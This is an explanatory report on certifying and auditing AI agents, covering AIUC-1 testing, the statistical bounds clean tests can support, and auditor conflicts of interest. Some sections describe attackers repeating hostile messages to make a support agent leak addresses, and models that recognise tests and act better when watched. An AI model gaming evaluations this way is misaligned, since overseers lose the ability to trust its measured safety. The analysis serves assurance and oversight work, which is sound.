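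The work starts with scoping, in which the company defines the product, sets up the test environment and identifies the first gaps, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified seller of customer-support agents. Moras's *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* reports that the testers of Cursor, a coding agent, used "a representative enterprise configuration" with its safeguards in place. A customer who has switched some of those safeguards off is using a configuration the testers didn't test. Tarnbrook's clients all have their own refund policies and help pages, so a test with one typical client's settings would be less informative for a retailer with an unusually complicated policy.

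Tarnbrook then gathers its policies, technical documents and test procedures. According to Sensiba, which sells these audits, the auditor also has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Reading the code can settle some questions that testing cannot. Suppose Tarnbrook's software gives the agent only the logged-in customer's orders. An auditor who reads that code and confirms it is in use can be fairly sure that no message will make the agent reveal another customer's address, because the agent never receives it. If the agent can look up any order and only its instructions protect other customers' addresses, the auditor has to rely on tests.

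AIUC's team helps the company seeking certification close its gaps, according to the audit firm Schellman. An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body is not allowed to give this kind of help. AIUC then tests for risks such as invented answers, prompt injection and unsafe use of tools, and the company fixes the weaknesses found. Cursor went through two rounds of testing, with several thousand scenarios in all.

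According to Sensiba, the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The report gives pass and fail rates for each category of risk, so a buyer who obtains it learns far more than from the certificate alone. Cursor offers its report, including the scope and detailed results, through its website. Schellman estimates that the process takes four to eight weeks, and Fin estimates four to ten.

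The certificate is valid for 12 months, with new tests at least every quarter and a full audit each year. LRQA, which also works with AIUC, says the quarterly tests consist of thousands of simulations. These tests give the certificate a clear advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, although Tarnbrook's supplier could still replace the model the day after a test.

The number of auditors is growing. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same combination of audit and adversarial testing. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

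A reliable total of certified products is hard to find. Besides Cursor, Fin and ElevenLabs, the certified companies include BlackLine and Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for auditors. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine's financial software received the certificate in November. Since June 2026, certified companies in the STAR Registry have been able to add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The entry for Ada, which also sells customer-service agents, describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product" (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*). If a company sells several agents, a buyer has to work out which ones the mark covers.

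### What a clean test can support

Suppose testers hold 1,000 typical conversations about refunds with Tarnbrook's agent, and it never makes a wrongful promise. If each conversation independently has a probability p of producing a wrongful promise, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. If the agent's failure rate were higher than that, a test of this size would have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrongful promise.

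The 0.3% figure is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate. The rule of three puts this bound at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. The last column of the table applies the bound to an agent that has 100,000 conversations of the same kind every month.

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound | Failures a month that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
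| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 2 |

The true number of failures may be much lower than the maximum in the table, or even zero. The retailer has better evidence about an agent with 5,000 clean trials than about one with 1,000, though the first agent isn't necessarily safer.

Testers have to divide even several thousand scenarios among many risks. If they spread 3,000 evenly over six kinds of failure, each kind gets 500, and a clean result supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only 0.6% for each. In the last section, Tarnbrook set itself a limit of one leak in 50,000 hostile messages. To support that limit by testing alone, it would need 150,000 hostile messages without a leak. Software can easily send that many, but a grader also has to read the replies, and it will make mistakes. If an automated grader misses one failure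 in five, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean trials rises from 0.3% to about 0.375%.

The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. If the testers wrote in English about ordinary returns, they learned little about customers who write in Portuguese or want to return half of a discounted bundle. For the same reason, hostile and ordinary conversations need separate bounds. A retailer who sees only "0.3%" can't tell which kind it covers, and the difference is large. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a 0.3% bound for attacks allows fewer than one successful attack in 100,000 conversations, while a 0.3% bound for ordinary conversations allows about 300 mistakes.

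Testers often produce many messages by rewording a few ideas. If 1,000 hostile messages are really 20 tricks in 50 wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the testers have run only 20 independent trials. The bound is then about 14% instead of 0.3%. In practice, the results for different wordings of a trick are partly correlated, so a report should give the number of distinct tricks as well as the number of messages.

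A retest that reuses the same scenarios can hide failures. Suppose the agent fails 30 of 1,000 scenarios in the first round, and Tarnbrook adds an instruction for each of the 30. The agent may pass all 1,000 in the second round and still fail 3% of new ones. The second round supports a bound on its failure rate only if the testers use scenarios that Tarnbrook hasn't seen.

The logs may be better evidence about ordinary mistakes than invented conversations are. If an auditor picks 1,000 of last month's refund conversations at random and finds no wrongful promise, the 0.3% bound applies to that month's conversations with real customers, who make spelling mistakes and odd requests. But logs can't show how the agent would respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

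### Attackers who keep trying

A failure rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Suppose Tarnbrook's agent does leak an address in response to only one hostile message in 50,000. An attacker whose software sends 100,000 different messages, each with that chance of success, has about an 86% chance of getting at least one address. The attacker can also learn from each refusal and share any message that works. Other people may then be able to reuse it until Tarnbrook blocks it.

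A fixed set of test messages doesn't capture how attackers adapt to a defence. Security researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had almost perfect scores against known attacks by designing new attacks for the particular defence. It's more realistic to give a few skilled testers a week each, let them build on whatever they discover, and report how far they got. If they fail, the retailer still doesn't have a failure rate, but it knows roughly how much effort an attack would take.

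Limits outside the model may help more than a better model. If Tarnbrook suspends an account after ten suspicious messages, an attacker with one account has a 0.02% chance of success at the rate above, and would need thousands of accounts to have a good chance. An auditor can confirm that the limit exists by reading the configuration and trying it out, but would again need to test whether it recognises suspicious messages.

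### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently when something in the conversation suggests a test. Invented customers tend to have names like Jane Doe and order numbers like 12345, and they make one strange demand after another. In 2026, developers and government testers found that output from the most advanced models often included a suspicion that they were being tested. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. The stated suspicions don't prove that the models behaved differently, but they make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

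Suppose an agent leaks an address in response to one hostile message in 500 when nothing suggests a test, but only one in 20,000 when something does. If nine out of ten test messages show signs of being a test, the testers will measure a leak rate of about one in 4,000, an eighth of the rate real attackers would see. Sending more messages of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Tests can also overstate the rate, since an agent might be more likely to leak an address that looks made up.

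Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by adapting real conversations and working through ordinary customer accounts. Schellman describes AIUC's tests as evaluating performance in production, which should remove some of the clues. Auditors can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate for similar conversations in the logs, and a large gap would be a warning. But if a model recognises even realistic tests, the remaining evidence has to come from its training and internal workings, which Tarnbrook can't access because it rents its model.

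### How far auditors rely on the company's word

The developer of the model does have that access and could share it with an auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of audits for companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Depending on the level of assurance, auditors could interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, the use of computing power and governance records. Some auditors might see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

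The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Can it rule out serious deception? | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | No | The peak of current practice |
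| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | No | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and examines systems and processes more fully | No | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor has enough access and evidence not to depend on the company's honesty | Yes | Not yet feasible |

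The AAL tiers describe only how much assurance an audit provides, so even a developer with poor safety practices could undergo an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers.

AAL-1 is a modest starting point. An auditor at this level might notice that a developer had left the worst results out of an otherwise thorough set of tests, or had supplied results for a slightly different model from the one it sells, but couldn't guarantee catching either. Georgia Tech's security score allegedly described a computer system that didn't exist, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have confirmed the score.

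The levels would still be useful as labels, because readers could see how much the auditor had to take on trust. Most outside assessments of AI currently rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers grant more access, they can often influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published. So far, no published audit appears to state its level.

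The proposal also has auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and attach conditions to their findings. For example, a finding about Tarnbrook's supplier might lapse automatically if the supplier retrains the model or removes a filter. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a step in this direction, and two of the proposal's many co-authors work for AIUC. But a fixed schedule is less precise than a condition because it doesn't account for when the system changes.

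### Rating what testers can't count

A failure rate can't measure everything a buyer wants to know. The retailer may want to know whether customers can tell that they are dealing with software, or who is responsible when the agent treats someone unfairly. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs the CertifAIEd scheme, which assesses AI systems against ethical criteria in four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor considers how people use the system and what harm it could do, decides which criteria apply, and collects evidence for each.

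This covers matters that test messages would not reveal, but it depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. Two competent assessors would probably agree on the number of leaked addresses but could disagree about whether a notice to customers is clear enough. IEEE also certifies individuals under the CertifAIEd name, so a Tarnbrook employee could hold a CertifAIEd certificate even if nobody has assessed Tarnbrook's agent.

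In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a prototype procedure intended to make such judgements more systematic. It examines both how an organisation built an AI system and what resulted. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and those whom the system affects. The assessor then interviews them about each stage of the work, from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after release, and collects data, code, models and documents.

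Each part of the work gets separate process and outcome ratings, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. One part, for example, is how well the system fits the organisation's existing work. Tarnbrook might earn a high process rating there because it consulted a client's support staff and got their approval, but a low outcome rating because the agent made more work for them than it saved.

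The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor didn't get enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first grade is a good idea that other schemes could copy. Under it, a company that withholds its logs gets a published result instead of withdrawing quietly, and a buyer can tell it apart from a company that opened its records and did badly.

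Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for an hour or two each.

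The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model would have missed. The firm had started the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and it had little evidence that the tool would work. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost knowledge through staff turnover, and the housing tool had passed through three teams. This is a good reason to assess a system early, while the people who made the decisions are still around.

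Some participants without a technical background also struggled with the questions, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance after presenting the procedure to them for ten minutes. Most thought it comprehensive and easy to learn, but three warned that assessors might differ in skill and judgement. One found it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Several wanted changes for companies that build on somebody else's model, such as an additional role for the firm that integrates it. The procedure in its present form would therefore fit Tarnbrook poorly.

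This is encouraging but thin evidence that structured interviews can bring out real problems. The researchers ran the pilots themselves and developed the rating scale partly from the first one. They collected no data on outcomes, such as how well the models performed, so the outcome ratings remain largely untried. Finding out whether the procedure improves AI systems would take a study of several years.

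Finding volunteers for such a study may be hard. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment, because internal teams know the business and the system better than an outsider does. A company with that attitude might still agree if a large client insisted, but it would have good reason to look for the most accommodating assessor.

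## Keeping certifiers and auditors independent

Under most voluntary schemes, Tarnbrook chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. The auditor will probably keep Tarnbrook as a client if it passes the company, and earns nothing extra for failing it. There is good evidence that this arrangement distorts audits, and some evidence that hiring auditors differently makes them more honest.

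### What an auditor loses by refusing

A certification body normally charges for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit whatever the result, but the initial audit is less than half of the work it hopes to get from a client. If that audit takes seven days, two surveillance audits and a renewal would add about 9.3 days over the next three years. A body that refuses to certify Tarnbrook may lose all of that later work to a competitor.

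This can matter even when the auditor is honest. Many findings are judgement calls, such as whether two untested releases are a major or a minor nonconformity. An auditor who likes the people at Tarnbrook and wants to come back may decide each doubtful point in their favour without noticing.

Certification bodies also have reasons to be strict. A scandal could cost one with thousands of clients far more than any single client is worth. Its accreditation body can also withdraw recognition, and a misled buyer might sue. But these risks all depend on somebody discovering the lax audit. If Tarnbrook's agent leaks an address, the retailer may never learn that an auditor overlooked the missing test.

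### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which from 1996 made its more polluting plants hire a private auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their approval every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their right to work. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

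Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this market for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The changes had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
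- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers also had readings repeated at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the audits falsely put a plant's emissions within the legal limit, often just below it, where a reading attracts little attention. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

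In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once. The result held in a comparison of each firm's reports for the two groups. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant could neither choose nor pay them, so the result was not simply due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, where the risk of punishment was greatest because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. More honest audits of AI companies might have much less effect if neither clients nor scheme owners acted on the results.

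The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, repeat visits would be a weak deterrent, because auditors could still attract clients with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

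The lesson applies better to some AI audits than to others. A second laboratory can repeat a chimney reading within days, and a second tester can repeat a test of Tarnbrook's agent if the company keeps the tested version available. A management-system audit is harder to repeat because it relies partly on interviews, and staff will have prepared better answers by the second visit.

### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

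Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's plants, but when certification is voluntary, a lenient certifier also affects who applies. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal, for up to $7,999 a year, that websites could display on their registration and payment pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked TRUSTe's members against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on test computers to look for spyware.

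On a list of about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these ratings, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman's figures imply that about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so on these numbers alone, seeing the seal was a reason to trust a site less.

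Edelman argued that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and that an easily obtained seal appeals most to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust. Edelman added in the blog post *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers get paid for each certificate but "get nothing for rejecting an applicant". TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

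Edelman suggested that users keep trusting such a seal because they learn slowly, so later members benefit from the credibility of the reputable companies that joined first. Judged by their later ratings, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006.

TRUSTe replied that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out no longer held certificates, that its own website had listed the third by mistake, and that it would test the fourth further. It also blamed peculiarities in SiteAdvisor's ratings. Edelman answered that the first two had held their seals for at least eight and 13 months, and that some of the mistaken listings had stayed up for at least 17 months.

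TRUSTe's criticism of the ratings had merit. Its rules did not limit how many emails a member could send, so a site could send large amounts of junk mail without breaking them. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But users who saw a "trust" seal probably expected some protection from junk mail and spyware, so TRUSTe could have misled them even if it enforced its rules perfectly.

A rival seal, BBBOnline, did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287, or about 1%. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. With so few untrustworthy sites, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3%, so it's not certain that the seal was better than no seal. BBBOnline's stricter approach also wasn't a commercial success. It had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates and eventually stopped accepting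 new applicants.

In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked its members every year. The commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Nobody could tell whether it had done the checks unless they saw its internal records, which made TRUSTe's own checking what Cihon and colleagues call a Potemkin attribute.

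### The allegations against Delve

Many software companies now prepare for audits with a compliance platform, which collects the evidence and often introduces them to an auditor. Delve sold such a platform, mainly for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. The company quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In March 2026 an anonymous client of Delve, working with people at other client companies, accused the company of fraud. Writing as DeepDelver (2026), the client alleges in the post *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and used audit firms that signed them without real checks. The client also describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public security page that was complete before the client had done any work. The page listed a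 penetration test and data-recovery exercises that the client says never happened.

DeepDelver says that Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. In Gujarat, prices below the cost of the work were a sign that auditors weren't doing it. But Delve had raised $32 million from investors in 2025, so it could have been selling at a loss to win customers.

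The accusers published leaked files, said to include 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a secondary account, says that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing any reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and wrote the final opinions, that clients could choose their own auditor, and that its minutes and policies were templates for clients to adapt. It argued that similar wording was to be expected because many companies adopt the same standard controls.

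This last argument holds for the client's description of its own system, since hundreds of small software firms may well describe theirs in much the same words. But the auditor's tests and results should differ from client to client. By Delve's account, clients received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. That was ordinary preparation if the draft contained only the client's description, but if it also contained the test results, the auditor only had to sign it, which is what the accusers allege and Delve denies.

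Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more conciliatory in a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, apologising to customers and writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free re-audits and penetration tests, and halting automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences and stolen the data, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context. Even if the files were stolen, they may still be genuine. The re-audits could be an implicit admission or a sensible way to calm worried customers.

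Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had dropped the company by April. WeMoral reports that a class action followed. In a June notice, the AICPA said it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promised action against any members who had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review. None of this establishes that the allegations are true.

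Delve's clients could suffer either way. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may be liable themselves. If Tarnbrook had bought a flawed report in good faith, it would still have given its retailer a false assurance.

A platform that supplies clients also worsens the auditor's conflict of interest. An auditor that finds 200 clients separately risks half a percent of its business by failing one of them. If a single platform sends all 200, an auditor that annoys the platform by failing one client could lose all of its business. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists other warning signs in these arrangements, such as a platform that sets the audit fee, imposes a deadline or charges the auditor for access to evidence.

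### Who checks the checkers

Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports must have their work reviewed by other accountants every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A new firm can therefore sell reports for some time before anyone has reviewed its work, as Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out. The firm under review also normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the firm it reviews.

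A peer reviewer can't tell from a single SOC 2 file whether the auditor copied it from another. The AICPA therefore gave reviewers new guidance in May 2026, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm finishes its audits implausibly fast or shows other signs of risk, the reviewer may check several of its reports, often about five, for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

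Comparing five reports is enough to expose a firm that copies every report from the same template. If the firm copied only three in ten, a random sample of five would include at least two copies about 47% of the time. A computer could compare all of a firm's reports at little cost if the firm had to hand them over.

For management-system certificates, the accreditation body is supposed to catch bad certifiers. ANAB, the American accreditation body, publishes its withdrawals and suspensions of accreditation with a short reason for each. The table shows the number of withdrawals from January 2020 to July 2026 and suspensions from 2022 to 2025. Some certifiers appear several times, once for each standard they gave up.

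| Stated reason | Withdrawals | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, after an acquisition | 10 | 0 |
| Voluntary, no further reason | 62 | 6 |
| ANAB's programme ended | 3 | 0 |
| A scheme's requirement | 1 | 0 |
| The war in Ukraine | 1 | 1 |
| Financial | 0 | 1 |
| "Financial/Nonconforming" | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 8 |

Only one of the 86 entries mentions a failure to meet requirements, and that one also mentions money. None of the withdrawals concerns ISO/IEC 42001, though one certification body withdrew its application for that standard in 2024.

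There are several possible explanations. ANAB may screen certification bodies well before it accredits them, or get them to correct problems without suspending anyone. It may also be reluctant to expel paying customers. And a body that expects to lose its accreditation can resign first, so that its departure is listed as "voluntary". The list doesn't show whether a certifier left because a line of business was unprofitable or because it expected an investigation, so a clean record on it is only weak evidence of good work.

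Accreditation bodies do sometimes act against bad certifiers. Two journalists in Dubai posed as directors of a nonexistent electrical firm and obtained an ISO 9001 certificate from an accredited company. The accreditation body investigated only after they published the story, but it withdrew the company's accreditation within three months, leaving the fate of nearly 1,500 certificates uncertain, according to Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance*. GAO's investigators also applied to Energy Star under a false name, and accreditation bodies could send in fake applicants themselves.

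It could also publish better records. SCC, Canada's accreditation body, already labels some withdrawals as enforced and others as voluntary in its *Accreditation Notices*, but it removes each notice after two years. A third label for certifiers that resign during an investigation would stop them from being listed as ordinary voluntary withdrawals.

### AIUC's several roles

AIUC combines more roles in one company than the other schemes do. It writes the standard, does the testing, advises applicants, issues the certificate and provides the insurance, and no accreditation body oversees it as ANAB oversees BSI.

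The objection is that AIUC earns more when more companies pass, and it controls both the requirements and the test. Outside auditors are only a limited check, because they need AIUC's approval to do this work.

AIUC's founders reply that they bear the losses. If a certified and insured agent does damage, the insurer pays, so lenient certification would cost AIUC money. TRUSTe, by contrast, lost nothing when one of its members put spyware on somebody's computer. AIUC's approach also has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical equipment was safe.

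The argument is stronger the more of the loss AIUC keeps. Suppose certifying a weak agent would earn AIUC $50,000 in fees and cause $80,000 in claims beyond what the premium covers. If AIUC pays all the extra claims, it loses $30,000 by passing the agent. If other insurers have taken on three-quarters of the risk, AIUC pays only $20,000 of those claims and gains $30,000. The other insurers would then have a strong reason to check AIUC's standards, and could probably do so better than most buyers.

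The founders' reply doesn't cover certified companies that buy no insurance from AIUC, or harm that never becomes a claim. A shopper whose address leaks may suffer badly but be unable to prove where the leak came from. An insurer can also protect itself by raising the premium, capping the payout or excluding a risk, none of which makes the agent safer. And in a new market, it may take years before there are enough claims to show that the standard was too lenient.

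AIUC could answer much of the objection by publishing the share of applicants that fail, the insurance claims involving certified agents and the share of losses it bears itself. It could also hand the final tests to laboratories that it doesn't own and that don't advise the applicant.

### Which remedies to copy

Repeat audits are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat arrangement for a voluntary scheme to adopt, because companies can keep choosing their auditors. Suppose a scheme has 100 certified companies, each paying $20,000 for an audit, and a second auditor rechecks the most important findings at 20 of them for $5,000 each. That would add 5% to the total cost and catch habitual offenders quickly. If an auditor falsifies ten audits in a year, there is an 89% chance that the scheme will recheck at least one of them. The rechecking firm shouldn't compete for the original audits, or it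 would have a reason to find fault.

If the rechecks have no consequences, though, the auditor's incentive hardly changes. The scheme owner would have to publish each auditor's results, link the auditor's pay to them, or remove auditors who repeatedly miss serious problems.

Random assignment addresses the conflict of interest more directly but is harder to introduce. Gujarat could cut off a plant's water and electricity for refusing an audit, but Tarnbrook can move to a scheme that lets it choose its auditor. Large buyers could prevent this by accepting only certificates from assigned auditors. AI audits also need more specialised knowledge than a standard pollution reading, so the scheme owner would have to pick at random from a shortlist of firms that understand the product.

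Pooled fees suit random assignment, since a company has little reason to haggle with an auditor it didn't choose. But someone has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat. A scheme owner that earns money from each certificate may also favour lenient auditors when it draws up the shortlist, so it shouldn't control the pool alone.

Publishing failure rates costs little, but the rates are easy to misread. A certification body that fails 2% of its applicants may be lenient, or its applicants may be well prepared, perhaps because the weak ones dropped out after stage 1. Failure rates are much more informative when clients are assigned to auditors at random, because every auditor then gets a similar mix. If two auditors each examine 40 randomly assigned companies and one fails two while the other fails ten, a gap that large would arise by chance about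 one time in 50. All certifiers would have to publish on the same terms because, as Farhi and colleagues showed, applicants avoid a strict certifier if it is the only one disclosing its rejections.

Another option is an oversight board with power over the auditors. In 2002, after several accounting scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the figure suggests how much poor work can go unnoticed where nobody inspects. The board's power comes from a law that covers every auditor of listed companies. A similar board for voluntary AI certification could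 expel an auditor from the schemes that had agreed to its authority, but could not stop it from selling certificates elsewhere.

Britain has chosen to start with the assessors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to convene professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance. The group would also work on a skills framework and on what information companies should share with assessors, which could lead to professional certification or registration of individual assessors. The department added an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

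A professional register should help with competence, which is a problem when an auditor may need only one year of experience with AI. It would do less about the conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors already had degrees, official approval and a three-year limit on working for the same plant, yet 29% of their audits contained a false pass. A register would be more useful if someone repeated enough audits to detect false reports, and if it could strike off the members who wrote them.

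## Choosing a route: cost, time and what the certificate earns

Applicants end up paying for assigned auditors and repeat checks. Tarnbrook has to weigh the price of each route against what the certificate will bring in, which for now is mostly business from clients. No certificate gives it much legal protection in the European Union or the United States, although several American states have considered changing that.

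### The three routes compared

The table compares a self-attested questionnaire, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a system-level audit similar to AIUC-1. The calculated figures apply to Tarnbrook and depend on the assumptions explained below.

| | Self-attestation | Management-system certification | System-level audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Whatever the company describes | How the company manages AI | One version and configuration of the agent, with its safeguards |
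| Evidence | Written answers, sometimes with documents | Records, interviews and samples of past work | Test results, code, settings and logs |
| Checker | Nobody, or software that grades the wording | A certification body, preferably with accreditation | An outside auditor and testers |
| Outside cost | $595 for an automated grade (published price, 2025) | $15,000 to $43,000 over three years (calculated) | $57,000 a year for the tests alone (calculated) |
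| Duration | About four weeks of one person's time (calculated) | Months of preparation, then 4.5 to 13 auditor days | Four to ten weeks (vendor estimates) |
| Renewal | Every year | Every three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Every year, with new tests each quarter |
| Main way it goes wrong | The answers are false or out of date | The company follows its own rules, but the rules are lax | The tests miss important failures, or the agent changes afterwards |

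A self-attestation costs far more in staff time than in fees. If Tarnbrook needs half an hour per question to find the evidence and answer, the 320 questions will take 160 hours, which comes to $12,000 at $75 an hour.

If a certification body charges $2,000 a day, an initial ISO/IEC 42001 audit would cost $9,000 to $26,000. Two surveillance audits, each a third as long, would bring the total to between $15,000 and $43,000. Preparation could cost as much again. A manager who spends half of each week on it for six months would work 520 hours, which comes to $39,000 at $75 an hour. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated much higher costs for a quality management system under the AI Act: €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up from scratch, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

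Human testers cost much more than automated testing. Tarnbrook needs 150,000 hostile messages to support its leak limit, which would cost $3,000 at two cents for each message and its automated grading. Three skilled testers working for a week at $1,500 a day each would add $22,500. Three lighter rounds later in the year, each with one tester and the same number of messages, would cost $10,500 apiece.

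Deeper examinations can cost far more. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, an outside evaluator, used about $400,000 of model time to investigate the part OpenAI's agents played in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the model time for free. Because this was an investigation of an incident at a leading developer, the figure can't be used to estimate Tarnbrook's bill. But the case shows that an outside examiner may depend on the company it examines for resources, even when it charges no fee.

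The US Defense Department estimated that a small contractor would spend about $37,000 over three years on a CMMC Level 2 self-assessment and about $105,000 on a Level 2 certification by a third party. The requirements are the same and neither figure includes the cost of meeting them, so the outside check nearly triples the cost of showing compliance.

### Where Tarnbrook should start

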